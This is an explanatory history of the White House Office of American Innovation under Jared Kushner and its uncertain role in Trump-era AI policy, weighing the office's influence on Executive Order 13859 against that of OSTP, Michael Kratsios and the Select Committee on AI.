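# The White House Office of American Innovation under Jared Kushner and its part in AI policy, 2017–2021

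## The office, its people and its place in the White House

The White House Office of American Innovation (OAI) was a small advisory office that President Donald Trump created on 27 March 2017 and placed under his son-in-law and senior adviser, Jared Kushner. It closed in January 2021, when Trump's first term ended, and the incoming Biden administration had no plans to revive it. It was meant to help run the federal government using business methods, and much of its effort went into replacing the government's old computer systems.

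AI policy was mainly the responsibility of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate federal research policy. Its leading figure on AI was Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer. But Kushner's office was more visible to technology companies. Politico wrote in July 2017 that the White House intended it as the "main point of contact" for the American tech industry, and Talking Points Memo's *Top Jared Kushner Deputy Will Also Serve As WH Deputy Chief* (2018) repeated the description. Given this role and a remit wide enough to include AI, the office may have contributed to Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative, the federal AI strategy. However, its staff was so small that possibly no one there worked on AI.

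### The founding memorandum

Trump set up the office by presidential memorandum, a signed directive much like an executive order. The White House text lists eleven members by job title, all White House staff. Besides Kushner, they included the president's chief of staff, his assistants for economic policy, domestic policy and strategic initiatives, and the vice president's chief of staff. The office was to recommend policies and plans to the president that would improve government operations and services, improve Americans' quality of life and spur job creation. To do this, it was to launch initiatives, coordinate the resulting plans, write reports for the president and collect ideas from inside and outside government. The memorandum did not give the office a budget, the power to make rules or authority over any department.

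The memorandum also went to two officials who were not members of Kushner's office: the directors of OSTP and of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the agency that prepares the president's budget and issues management instructions to the rest of government. Kushner's office had to consult both, but the memorandum gave him no authority over the OSTP director's work on AI. For a long time the requirement to consult that director had little practical effect, because OSTP had no confirmed director.

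In its announcement the same day, the White House promised task forces on seven kinds of work:

- modernizing government services and information technology
- improving services to veterans
- infrastructure projects
- regulatory and process reform
- manufacturing jobs
- the drug and opioid epidemic
- "workforce of the future" programs

AI is not on the list. The first and last items could easily have led to it, since a government that replaces its computers or retrains its workers will eventually have to deal with AI, but the announcement did not mention that connection.

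A senior official told the Associated Press, in *Trump Is Creating a New White House Office Run By His Son-in-Law* (2017), that the office's members had already been meeting since shortly after the inauguration and that it would report directly to the president. BuzzFeed News' *Jared Kushner’s Pet Project Doesn't Have A Signature Accomplishment* (March 2018) traces the office to the Strategic Innovation Group, an internal think tank that Kushner and the chief strategist Steve Bannon tried to build in early 2017. Their allies disagreed about how far to involve business in policy, the chief of staff Reince Priebus began sending his own people to the meetings, and the joint venture fell apart. Kushner's half became OAI. It began as a circle of advisers around Kushner and got its title from Trump's memorandum, which helps explain why it had a very broad mission but almost no administrative machinery.

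### Kushner and his staff

*Here Are All the Jobs Jared Kushner Is Doing* (Abramson, 2017) pointed out on the day of the announcement that Kushner was 36 and had never worked in government. He already had several other assignments, including diplomacy. Most of the holders of the eleven titles in the memorandum had large jobs elsewhere in the White House, so he had less help than the list suggests. By March 2018, BuzzFeed News counted five or six people in the office, some of whom also had other White House duties.

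Three aides did much of the daily work in 2017. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors, was the president's director of strategic initiatives and directed the American Technology Council, a group of senior officials concerned with federal information technology. Reed Cordish, a Baltimore property developer and friend of Kushner's, was assistant to the president for intragovernmental and technology initiatives, but Mitchell noted in *Trump tech adviser Reed Cordish out after a year* that he spent most of his time on infrastructure and workforce training. Matt Lira, a Republican congressional aide who had advised House majority leader Kevin McCarthy, was special assistant to the president for innovation policy and initiatives. He laid out the office's plans at a public event in June 2017. According to Nextgov's *White House Office of American Innovation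 Lays Out Priorities* (2017), government modernization came first, followed by workforce, apprenticeships and infrastructure. AI was not among the priorities Nextgov reported.

This team broke up early in 2018. Dina Powell, one of the original members, left in January. Federal Times (2018) reported that the White House confirmed on 16 February that Cordish was returning to his family's company and that Brooke Rollins would replace him. Rollins had run the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank in Austin, for 15 years, according to The Texas Tribune (2018). Like Cordish, she had no evident background in technology. Gary Cohn, the president's economic adviser and another original member, resigned soon afterwards.

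Liddell's move matters most for the AI order. The White House named him deputy chief of staff for policy coordination on 19 March 2018 (Bur 2018, citing the official statement). Bur found no information yet on what would happen to his work for Kushner, but according to the press release quoted by Talking Points Memo, Liddell would continue his work in OAI and also oversee the office's policy process. The Milken Institute's 2019 speaker biography, *Chris Liddell*, describes his new job as overseeing all aspects of the White House policy process.

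Liddell was therefore no longer simply Kushner's deputy when Trump signed the AI order eleven months later. A presidential order on almost any subject would normally have passed through the process Liddell ran, whether or not OAI was interested in it. Evidence that Liddell handled the AI order would not, on its own, show that Kushner's office did.

Nextgov's *Office of American Innovation Leader Takes New Job* (2018) reports that Kushner still led the office after the promotion, with Rollins and Lira on his staff and Josh Raffel, the communications director, about to leave. The team was probably similar in February 2019, when the AI order was issued, though the evidence for this is reporting from March 2018. Rollins was still in the White House in 2020, when she became acting director of the Domestic Policy Council. Ja'Ron Smith, the office's deputy director until November 2020, took that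 post only in April 2019, two months after the order. If this reconstruction is right, Lira was the only member of the small staff whose own job was technology policy at the time of the order.

### The science office and Michael Kratsios

OSTP had its own staffing problems. By March 2018, more than a year into the administration, Trump had not named a director. Nextgov's *This is What The White House Science And Tech Office Has Been* (2018) put the staff at about 50, against more than 130 at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Even so, OSTP was many times the size of Kushner's office, and its work included AI. AI was the first heading in the list of achievements that OSTP released that month, which included a project in which the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Energy applied machine learning to veterans' health data.

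The same list shows how much the two offices' work overlapped. OSTP also claimed part of the credit for the American Technology Council and the Modernizing Government Technology Act, which created a fund for replacing old systems. Liddell and Cordish had worked on both.

The Senate confirmed the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier as director of OSTP on 2 January 2019, after the office had gone almost two years without one. He had been in the job for only about a month when Trump signed the AI order. Kratsios had filled much of the gap. He had come to the White House in 2017 from Peter Thiel's investment firm and was deputy chief technology officer, with the post of chief technology officer above him also vacant. The Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer on 1 August 2019. From July 2020 until the end of the term he also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and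 engineering.

Kratsios did his main work on the AI order as a deputy, without Senate confirmation. The vacancies above him left him free to speak for the White House on technology and made him the natural person for companies and agencies to approach about AI, but they did not raise his rank. Kushner was a senior adviser with a family tie to the president, and Liddell was an assistant to the president, the highest grade of White House staff. An official in Kratsios's position had good reason to want both men's support for anything that needed the president's signature. This is one plausible way Kushner could have influenced AI policy without his office writing any of it.

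### How an office without legal powers got things done

Rich Beutel, a former congressional lawyer on government purchasing, doubted at first that OAI could enforce anything. He told Federal Times (2018) that when he raised this with one of the office's leaders, the leader replied that Liddell was "a force of nature". That was a fair account of how the office worked. A senior White House official told the paper that the staff was tiny but senior, and could call meetings, set deadlines and hold people to them. The office planned its goals in six-month rounds. According to Liddell, it led some projects and supported others, depending on what each one needed.

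The office's influence rested on Kushner's access to the president. If an agency head ignored a deadline, Kushner could take the matter to Trump the same day. He kept that access after the office's best-known period. Bennett (2020), in *Inside Jared Kushner’s Unusual White House Role*, reported that he could walk into the Oval Office and weigh in on any decision. He lost some influence for a time when his top-level security clearance was withdrawn in early 2018, and BuzzFeed News thought the loss tied him more closely to the innovation office. He was then getting a weekly update on government technology, and his main interests in the office's work were technology and prison reform.

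The office relied on other parts of government to carry out its work. Mike Hettinger, a former Republican chief of staff in the House, told Federal Times that OAI used OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing and property agency, as its "arms and legs". The Centers of Excellence, teams that help agencies modernize their technology, were housed in GSA for this reason.

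The office's other instrument was what Lira called the White House's "power of convening". Abramson (2017) reported in *Jared Kushner Was Tasked With Reforming Government Technology* that staff met the chief information officers of the large federal agencies, and that on 19 June 2017 the office brought technology executives to Washington for the council's first meeting. Tim Cook of Apple, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended. Such events ended after August 2017, when Trump blamed "both sides" for white nationalist violence in Charlottesville, Virginia, and the administration's business councils collapsed. Contacts with the industry continued privately. BuzzFeed News found the office working with the Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google, Amazon and Twitter. The association's president called Kushner's team "constructive partners".

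People disagree about how much the office achieved. More than a dozen people in or near the White House told BuzzFeed News that they did not really know what it was for. People working on government technology said that civil servants were doing the work and that Trump's aides had not changed it. Officials answered that the office had deliberately avoided the big political fights and sought "singles and doubles", with projects that might take several years or several administrations. Both accounts have some merit. Part of the office's early influence came from vacancies elsewhere, since the government had no permanent chief information officer for the first year. After Suzette Kent took that job, Margaret Weichert, OMB's deputy director for management, told Congress that OMB and Kent were ready to take over technology matters from OAI, according to Nextgov. Weichert added that the two offices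 still worked closely on strategy. Kushner's office may therefore already have been handing over technology, its strongest subject, by the time of the AI order.

### The senators' letter and the lawsuit

An early complaint about the private meetings concerned OpenGov, a software company worth about $180 million and by far the smallest firm at the June 2017 gathering. A law professor called its invitation "a textbook example of cronyism." Lira replied that inviting the company had been his idea, not Kushner's (Morris, 2017).

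On 25 April 2018 two Democratic senators, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Gary Peters of Michigan, wrote to the White House chief of staff, John Kelly. The letter, reproduced in full in *Cortez Masto Raises Concerns Over Potential Conflicts of Interest* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2018), opens by naming AI among the fields that need strong leadership, but makes no specific charge about AI. The senators objected to off-the-record meetings with technology companies, to unexplained claims of work on hurricane recovery in Puerto Rico, and to Kushner's failure to put his assets in a blind trust. They called the office's goal admirable but warned that it might be "a vehicle for cronyism and waste". They asked for the names and dates of service of all past and present members, and for the date, attendees and subject of every meeting with a company. A full answer would have clarified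 much about the office's part in AI policy. The White House had not replied when Nextgov asked in May (*Lawmakers Question the Office of American Innovation’s Activities and Ethics*, 2018).

Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that challenges executive branch conduct, and Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on food and water policy, sued in February 2018 for records they had each requested from the office in 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. One request concerned water systems, and the other sought the office's agendas, minutes, calendars and communications on infrastructure. The office had confirmed that it received the requests but never decided whether to comply, though Democracy Forward said it had refused even to acknowledge them. Democracy Forward argued that an office with such wide powers had to obey the same disclosure law as OMB and OSTP. According to *Trump Administration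 Can't Hide Jared Kushner-led Office From FOIA Requests* (Kwong, 2018), the government argued that the office existed solely to advise the president and so fell outside the act.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly agreed with the government on 9 January 2019, a month before the AI order. Her opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Democracy Forward Foundation v. White House Office of American Innovation* (2019), gives two reasons. First, the act covers only an "agency", and courts have held since a 1980 Supreme Court decision that no unit of the White House Office, the president's immediate staff, is one. Second, even without that rule, OAI would not have counted as an agency, because it did not exercise "substantial authority independent of the President". The plaintiffs had pointed to its separate structure and its duties of launching initiatives and coordinating plans.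 Kollar-Kotelly replied that every named member worked for the president or vice president, and that the duties all served the single mission of making recommendations to the president.

The ruling is good evidence of what the office could lawfully do. But an adviser without independent authority can still have great influence if the president listens, and the ruling is weak evidence of what the office actually did. Kollar-Kotelly dismissed the case at the first stage by comparing the complaint with the founding memorandum, and heard no testimony about daily practice.

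OSTP, unlike OAI, counts as an agency under the act. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that its forerunner, the Office of Science and Technology, was an agency because advising the president was not its only function. The public could therefore request OSTP's papers on AI under the act, while Kushner's office had no duty to release its own. Kollar-Kotelly also refused the plaintiffs' request to gather evidence about how OAI worked, according to the Department of Justice's *Democracy Forward Found. V. White House Office of Am. Innovation* (2019), so the lawsuit ended without making any of the office's calendars or minutes public.

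## What the official orders assigned to each office

Because the office's papers stayed closed, the published orders are the strongest evidence of who was responsible for what. They assigned work on the government's own computers to a council that Kushner's aides ran, and work on AI research to OSTP. One sentence in the 2019 AI order connects the two areas.

### The American Technology Council

Trump signed *Executive Order 13794* (2017) on 28 April 2017, a month after he set up Kushner's office, and his press office released it on 1 May. The order created the American Technology Council (ATC) to coordinate the government's use of information technology and the advice the president received about it. The Federal Register text, the White House's *Establishment of the American Technology Council* (2017), lists 19 members by title, including Trump as chairman. The others included the vice president,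 three cabinet secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the heads of OMB, OSTP and GSA. Most of the remaining members were White House advisers and technology officials.

Three of the seats went to OAI leaders Kushner, Cordish and Liddell. OSTP's two seats belonged to posts that were still vacant, and Kratsios, as a deputy, could attend only by invitation.

The director held most of the practical power. The director could chair the council's working groups, including a deputies committee that prepared issues for decision, or choose who chaired them. Trump could appoint anyone employed in the Executive Office of the President as director, and he chose Liddell. But the council had no say over national security systems and took no authority away from OMB or any agency. Agencies were only "encouraged" to cooperate with it. The council was to end on 20 January 2021, and its founding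 order does not mention AI.

That order does not mention Kushner's office either, as FedScoop's *President Trump creates modernization-focused American Technology Council* pointed out, but other sources tie the council to OAI. Axios' *Trump plans summit with tech titans* (2017) reported that officials described the council as part of OAI's efforts and that Liddell and Cordish would run it. Seven weeks later, the White House's *The American Technology Council Summit to Modernize Government Services* credited OAI with having "launched" the council that week. The council had existed on paper since April, so this must refer to its first meeting. By that account, the closest the summit came to AI was a discussion of using "big data" to improve services and reduce fraud. In August, Nextgov's *Why the American Technology Council Stands As Others Disband* (2017) still treated the two bodies as a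 pair.

This is good evidence that Kushner's office ran the council in 2017. Legally, though, the council was a presidential body with a much wider membership, and its tie to OAI depended on who held a few positions.

### Machine learning in the research budget

The official documents on AI begin with a budget memo. Each year OMB and OSTP send agencies a list of research to prioritize in their budget proposals. The OSTP director had usually taken a leading role in preparing the memo and signed it with the budget director. In 2017 Kratsios signed in the OSTP director's place, according to the American Institute of Physics's *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*. He was therefore doing part of the OSTP director's job on AI about 18 months before the AI order.

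*FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, a memo of 17 August 2017 from OMB director Mick Mulvaney and Kratsios, set five priority areas: military superiority, security, prosperity, energy and health. It does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence", but under prosperity it includes machine learning in an alphabetical list of six emerging technologies, alongside others such as gene editing and energy storage. Agencies were to continue basic research in these fields, expand it where necessary, and cut back on later-stage work that industry was already funding. The memo encouraged "budget neutral" investments, so money for the priorities would have to come from existing budgets.

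Trump's budget request for fiscal 2019, sent to Congress in February 2018, discusses AI and high-performance computing in its research chapter, the White House's *Research and Development* (2018). The passage covers basic AI research at the National Science Foundation, self-driving and unmanned systems at the Department of Transportation, algorithms to speed up military decisions, and the analysis of large data sets in cancer research. It gives no total for AI. Its only dollar figure is $811 million for the Department of Energy's advanced computing program, which pays for supercomputers with many uses besides AI.

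The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) emphasized both documents. Its *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) describes the budget request as the first to designate AI an administration research priority. It also reports that unclassified federal research spending on AI and related technologies had grown by more than 40% since 2015. Some of that growth came under the Obama administration, since Trump did not take office until 2017.

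### The Select Committee on AI

Kratsios announced the Select Committee on AI on 10 May 2018, at a White House summit with industry and academic researchers. It sat under the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which presidents coordinate science policy. Under the council's charter, the committee's joint chairs were OSTP, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. The other members were the under secretaries responsible for research at Defense, science at Energy and standards at Commerce, the director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, and representatives of the National Security Council, OMB and the federal chief information officer.

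The committee's main job was to coordinate AI research plans across agencies and advise on priorities, including those that mattered for national security. Its other duties were to encourage partnerships with universities and companies and to look for ways to give outside researchers better access to federal data and computing power. Like Kushner's office, it had no money of its own and could not make rules.

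The charter gave OAI no seat, but it allowed the co-chairs, OSTP and its two partners, to invite other parts of the Executive Office of the President, including OAI. The federal chief information officer's staff did have a seat, and the chief information officer also sat on the ATC, so the two bodies could exchange advice months before the AI order required it.

The committee first met in June 2018. According to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018), members worked on policies to give AI research priority, make better use of federal data and computing for researchers, and train new AI researchers. By late November, the committee had moved on to the government's strategic plan for AI research and how to track its progress (AI Select Committee, 2018). The three earlier subjects all became parts of the order that Trump signed in February 2019, so much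 of its content had already been under discussion in a body where Kushner's office had no place. This overlap does not prove that the committee wrote the order.

### Executive Order 13859

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) opens with the policy of keeping the United States ahead in AI research and use. Section 1 gives five principles for the American AI Initiative:

- drive technological breakthroughs in government, industry and universities
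- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment
- train workers to develop and use AI
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values"
- open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology from rivals

Section 2 sets six objectives for agencies: sustained investment in research; better access to federal data, models and computing; fewer barriers to using AI; standards that make systems harder to attack; training; and an action plan to protect the American lead.

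Section 3 matters most for the division of labor. It makes the Select Committee the coordinator of the whole initiative and lets the committee's co-chairs, from OSTP, NSF and DARPA, decide which agencies have to carry it out.

Under section 4, agencies that fund research had to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority", following the annual memo, whose 2017 edition Kratsios had signed. They had to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but the order set no minimum. Each year they had to send their plans to the directors of OMB and OSTP. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations from Congress, they also had to list the programs involved and estimate the spending on each.

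Sections 5 to 8 contain the dated tasks. Nine of the deadlines run from the day of signing.

| Deadline | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (12 May 2019) | Public notice asking which federal data and models need better access or quality | OMB director |
| 90 days | Study of barriers to using federal data and models | OMB, with the Select Committee |
| 90 days | Recommendations on AI education and training | Select Committee |
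| 120 days (11 June 2019) | New guidance on inventories of data and source code | OMB, with its interagency councils and the Select Committee |
| 120 days | Action plan to protect the American advantage in AI | National security adviser, with the OSTP director |
| 180 days (10 August 2019) | Consideration of ways to improve the data that AI researchers most want | All agencies |
| 180 days | Report to the president on cloud computing for AI research | Select Committee, with GSA |
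| 180 days | Memorandum on the regulation of AI | OMB director, with the directors of OSTP, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council |
| 180 days | Plan for federal work on technical standards | Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology |

OMB leads four of the nine tasks, more than any other body. It also carried out work for OAI, but it was itself responsible for these four. The Select Committee leads two tasks and has a part in two more, while OAI has none.

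Some duties had no deadline. Six agencies with powerful computers, including the Departments of Energy and Defense and NASA, were to give AI work priority when they allocated computing time. Agencies that award education grants were to treat AI as a priority in existing fellowship and service programs, with a preference for American citizens where the law allowed.

The memorandum on regulation had the widest reach of these tasks, because it would guide every agency that regulates products or industries using AI. OMB had to publish a draft for comment before issuing the final version, and regulators then had 180 days to send OMB their plans for following it. The order gives little help on what the memorandum should cover. Section 9 defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", followed by a list of kinds of research and infrastructure. That definition may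 work for a budget, but it would not help a regulator decide whether a lender's scoring software counts as AI.

The regulation task also shows why shared membership is a poor test of Kushner's influence. The heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council were both members of OAI, so by that test Kushner would have been involved in this memorandum and in almost any other domestic order from the Trump White House.

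### The clauses on the two councils

Section 5(d) is the part of the order that comes closest to involving Kushner's office. It requires the Select Committee to provide technical expertise to the American Technology Council, "as appropriate", on AI and the modernization of federal technology, data and digital services.

The clause requires the Select Committee to provide expertise to the ATC, but does not require it to consult the ATC about its own work. For example, if the ATC wanted to replace the software an agency uses to process benefit claims, it could ask the Select Committee whether machine learning could sort the claims. The Select Committee, however, could plan a new research program without consulting the ATC. The clause sets no deadline and requires no report, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives the Select Committee wide discretion not to act. It covers AI only as a tool for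 the government's own systems, the area of AI closest to OAI's existing work.

By February 2019 the ATC was also less clearly Kushner's. Members were listed by title. Kushner still had his, but Cordish had left, and Liddell's new title was not on the list, although he could have stayed on as the council's director. OSTP now had a director to fill its seat. In 2017 the line would have pointed fairly directly to Kushner's team, but it was more ambiguous by the time Trump signed it.

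The drafters more likely added section 5(d) after going through the existing councils that might need advice on AI and pointing them to the Select Committee, because section 7(c) uses almost the same words to require the committee to provide technical expertise on AI and the workforce to the National Council for the American Worker. Someone from OAI may instead have asked for section 5(d) to secure the ATC a share in the new initiative.

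Trump had created that council in July 2018 through the White House's *Executive Order 13845* (2018) to develop a national strategy for job training. Its early tasks included a publicity campaign covering, among other topics, the jobs that technologies such as AI would create. Its co-chairs were the secretaries of commerce and labor, the president's domestic policy assistant and the adviser in charge of the Office of Economic Initiatives. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and Kushner's wife, held that last post. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2018), Trump thanked her for leading the White House workforce initiative.

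The founding order does not name OAI or give Kushner a seat. It gives seats to Liddell, as deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, and to the two OAI members who ran domestic and economic policy. These seats created personal ties to OAI but did not give the office itself a role. Workforce programs had been on OAI's original list, but by the summer of 2018 other officials formally led the main White House body on the subject.

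The OSTP director was a member of both the ATC and the workers' council, so each was already connected to the government's AI specialists. The two clauses formalized this connection but added little to it. They show that the drafters expected federal technology and job training to need advice on AI and wanted the Select Committee to provide it.

Published orders do not record the meetings and edits behind them, so Kushner or Liddell could have pushed for the whole initiative without being mentioned. OAI's absence from the text is also weak evidence that it was not involved, because the order assigned work to agencies and OAI only advised the president. The assignments the order did make are better evidence. Trump had to put someone in charge of coordinating the initiative, and he chose a committee that OSTP co-chaired.

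### The complaint about money

The order provided no new money. *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding*, Cornillie's analysis for Bloomberg Government, credits OSTP with much of the drafting and reports objections to the lack of funding. Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, complained that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected the initiative to fall flat without more money for research, training and infrastructure. Cornillie added that some directives restated work already under way. For example, sharing government data with AI researchers had been federal policy since at least the Obama administration's AI strategy of October 2016.

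Bloomberg Government counted about $592 million in unclassified federal AI contracts in fiscal 2018, and the Pentagon had requested about $1.9 billion for AI-related programs in fiscal 2019. These sums were modest compared with China's plans to increase its AI research spending tenfold.

In a press release on the day of signing, *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the White House said the initiative would "focus the resources of the Federal government" on AI by directing agencies to prioritize it within their research missions. This argument supports redirecting money but does not answer the complaint about total funding. However, no executive order can appropriate funds, and section 10 makes this one "subject to the availability of appropriations". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a better criticism. He liked the order's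 priorities but thought that, to be "transformative", it needed a request to Congress for more research money.

Steve Harris of the contractor Dell EMC Federal thought a mandate mattered as well as funding, because some agencies did not feel empowered to invest in AI. The reporting rule in section 4 also had some value, because the government had not yet published an estimate of its agencies' annual AI spending. Federal Budget IQ (2019) found the first such data in a budget supplement that autumn.

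### AI orders in Trump's second term

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (January 2025) assigned the president's science adviser, a special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to write an AI action plan. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force that reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026).

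## What reporters and participants recorded

The White House held four meetings with technology companies in 2017 and 2018 that bear on Kushner's part in AI policy. His office organized the first, which concerned the government's own computers. OSTP organized the next two, including the only one entirely about AI. The fourth took place two months before Trump signed the AI order. Its invitation included Kushner's first name, which is the best evidence that he was personally involved in AI policy. No known account credits him or his staff with writing the order.

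### The technology summit of June 2017

The White House counted 18 chief executives and three university presidents among the guests at OAI's summit on 19 June 2017. According to Abramson, the program had ten working sessions over four hours, meant to improve government technology, secure federal systems and cut costs. The administration thought the savings could reach $1 trillion over ten years. It sent the guests questions in advance and let each chief executive bring a specialist.

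Kushner opened the event with a speech, much of which was about old equipment, according to Nextgov's *Kushner Finds Government Open to Change* (2017). The government had more than 6,000 data centers, and he thought it could merge most of them and move them to the cloud. Some of its systems were up to 56 years old, and the Pentagon still occasionally used floppy disks. A website for veterans had 532 forms, some of which did not work in certain browsers. Kushner said OAI had helped the House revise the Modernizing Government Technology Act and was working with the Senate to pass it. Nextgov did not report him saying anything about AI.

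Jeff Bezos of Amazon, one of the guests, raised the subject of AI during the closing discussion. The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion With the American Technology Council* (2017), stops before the guests speak, but GeekWire transcribed some of their comments from a White House video. Bezos thanked Kushner for forming the "innovation council" and suggested that the government buy commercial technology, retrain workers, and work on machine learning and AI "in every way at every level". He said every part of government could use AI to improve its services, which was close to what OAI was already trying to do with other technology.

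Two more guests made requests that resemble parts of the later AI order, though neither request was specifically about AI. According to Nextgov's *Think Beyond Modernization, Tech Execs Told Trump* (2017), Satya Nadella of Microsoft asked for more government spending on research, and the venture capitalist John Doerr wanted the administration to open federal data sets to the public.

Tim Cook of Apple praised Kushner's work, saying its benefits would come over 5, 10 and 20 years. This is weak evidence of what the office achieved, because Cook was Kushner's guest and was sitting beside the president. Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer under Obama, had less reason to flatter. She called much of Trump's agenda "deeply disturbing" but attended because she thought that dull subjects such as procurement rules and cloud computing determine whether government works. She did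 not list AI among those subjects.

Kushner therefore heard a direct case for AI at his own event, 20 months before the order. The reports all date from around the summit, so they cannot show whether his office acted on what he heard.

### OSTP's emerging technology event

OSTP held its own event, "American Leadership in Emerging Technology", on 22 June 2017, and Kratsios gave the opening remarks, according to the White House. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Trump Met With Execs at AT&T, Verizon, and GE to Discuss 5G* (2017), describes the guests as venture capitalists and executives from the telecommunications and drone industries, including the heads of AT&T and General Electric. The three working groups covered drones, wireless technology and the financing of new companies, according to Axios' *Trump will discuss drones, wireless tech with investors, execs*, so none was about AI.

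*Remarks at a Meeting With Business Leaders on United States Leadership in Emerging Technology*, the official record of Trump's speech, notes that he referred to the vice president and the commerce secretary, but it does not mention Kushner. It omits the guests' introductions, so Kushner may still have attended.

Axios added that OSTP had been important to the White House's AI work under Obama but was "far less active" under Trump. So in June 2017, neither office had made AI a visible priority. OSTP acted first, with the research budget memo that August.

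### The AI summit of May 2018

OSTP held the Trump White House's first AI summit on 10 May 2018, with Kratsios as host, according to Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018). FedScoop obtained a White House list of 41 companies and 10 academics, which included John Deere and Quest Diagnostics as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 100 people took part, including government officials. They met in two rounds of small sessions, which covered general subjects such as research, training and regulation, and the use of AI in particular industries.

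Kushner also attended the summit. *CSAIL director invited to White House AI summit*, a notice from MIT's AI laboratory, names him and Kratsios among the participants but does not describe what Kushner did. The summary by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy prints Kratsios's speech and mentions "senior staff from the White House" without naming Kushner. His presence may have led company executives to take the event more seriously, but it does not show that he or OAI planned it.

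In the speech, Kratsios set out a policy of light regulation. He argued that AI was in its infancy and that most of its benefits and dangers were still unknown, so the government had no good reason to intervene in advance. He said the government had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off, and that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts." He also argued that strict rules drive innovation abroad, and complained that drones were delivering medicine in Rwanda while American regulations banned the same thing in Raleigh, North Carolina.

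The comparison with early flight supports holding back while a technology is new, but it doesn't show when the government should stop waiting. *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won't get heavy hand*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, noted that the Obama administration had also warned against rushing to regulate AI but had wanted assurances that the systems would be safe and secure.

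Kratsios was more willing to intervene over jobs. He called some job losses "inevitable" and said the government could not wait for the market to solve the problem. A year earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had said that AI displacing workers was "not even on my radar screen." Kratsios pointed to apprenticeships, a proposal to let workers use federal student grants for short courses, and at least $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education.

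He also wanted to give AI researchers more access to national laboratories and federal data, and to bring AI into government. He cited a GSA pilot project that used AI to predict regulatory compliance and so reduce the need for auditors. OSTP was evidently ready to speak for the White House on AI even on subjects like this one, which overlapped with the work of Kushner's office.

Most guests who commented were favorable, but several wanted more than Kratsios had offered. Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive, called for a national AI strategy with government research funding and more open data. He also thought privacy, ethics and the effect on jobs deserved careful analysis. Arvind Krishna of IBM argued that AI systems should be able to explain their conclusions "so people can trust it". Ian Buck of the chipmaker Nvidia welcomed plans to share government data, according to *Tech leaders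 push for more White House focus on AI*, an Associated Press report on Fox Business. Dean Garfield, who led a technology trade group, called the administration's attention to AI "better late than never" but was optimistic about its approach.

Two former Obama officials were harsher. Robert Seamans, a former White House economist, told the Associated Press that AI had been "a huge missed opportunity up until this point". John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, saw both the late start and the vacancy in his old post as part of a wider lack of commitment to technology.

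The White House excluded reporters from the summit, and EPIC (2018), a privacy group, objected that the public had no part in it either. Through a records request to NSF, EPIC obtained an email in which Kratsios wrote that industry and academia had received the summit well. As the host, he had an interest in saying so, and his guests were mostly companies that stood to gain from light regulation. EPIC and several scientific organizations petitioned OSTP to invite public comments on AI policy, which suggests that outsiders also saw OSTP as the office in charge.

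### The December 2018 meeting

The "Industries of the Future" meeting took place in the West Wing on 6 December 2018. According to *Amidst Trade War, Google, IBM, Oracle Head to White House for Tech* (2018), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, the invitation was from "Jared/Ivanka/Michael/Chris", presumably Kushner, Ivanka Trump, Kratsios and Liddell. The invitation listed AI, robotics and 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, as major topics.

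The chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm attended the meeting, as did Steve Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone, the heads of leading engineering universities, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Bezos, who had made the case for AI at Kushner's summit, did not attend. Bloomberg's *Trump's Top Trade Adviser Meets With Silicon Valley Leaders* reports that the officials there included Kushner, the trade representative Robert Lighthizer and the economic adviser Larry Kudlow.

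Ivanka Trump seems to have done more of the organizing than her husband. Fox Business' *Tech execs at White House field ideas for US dominance*, another Associated Press report, reports that she took an active role in coordinating the meeting. The Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger warns tech, political leaders at White House about unregulated AI* also names her as an organizer and mentions Kushner only as an attendee.

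Kissinger warned the group about unregulated AI and referred them to an article he had published in *The Atlantic* that June. His view differed from the policy Kratsios had announced in May. Several participants told the Associated Press that the group had mostly discussed how government and business could work together to speed up technologies such as AI, and that some had raised concerns about its ethical use. Sundar Pichai of Google called the discussion "productive and engaging".

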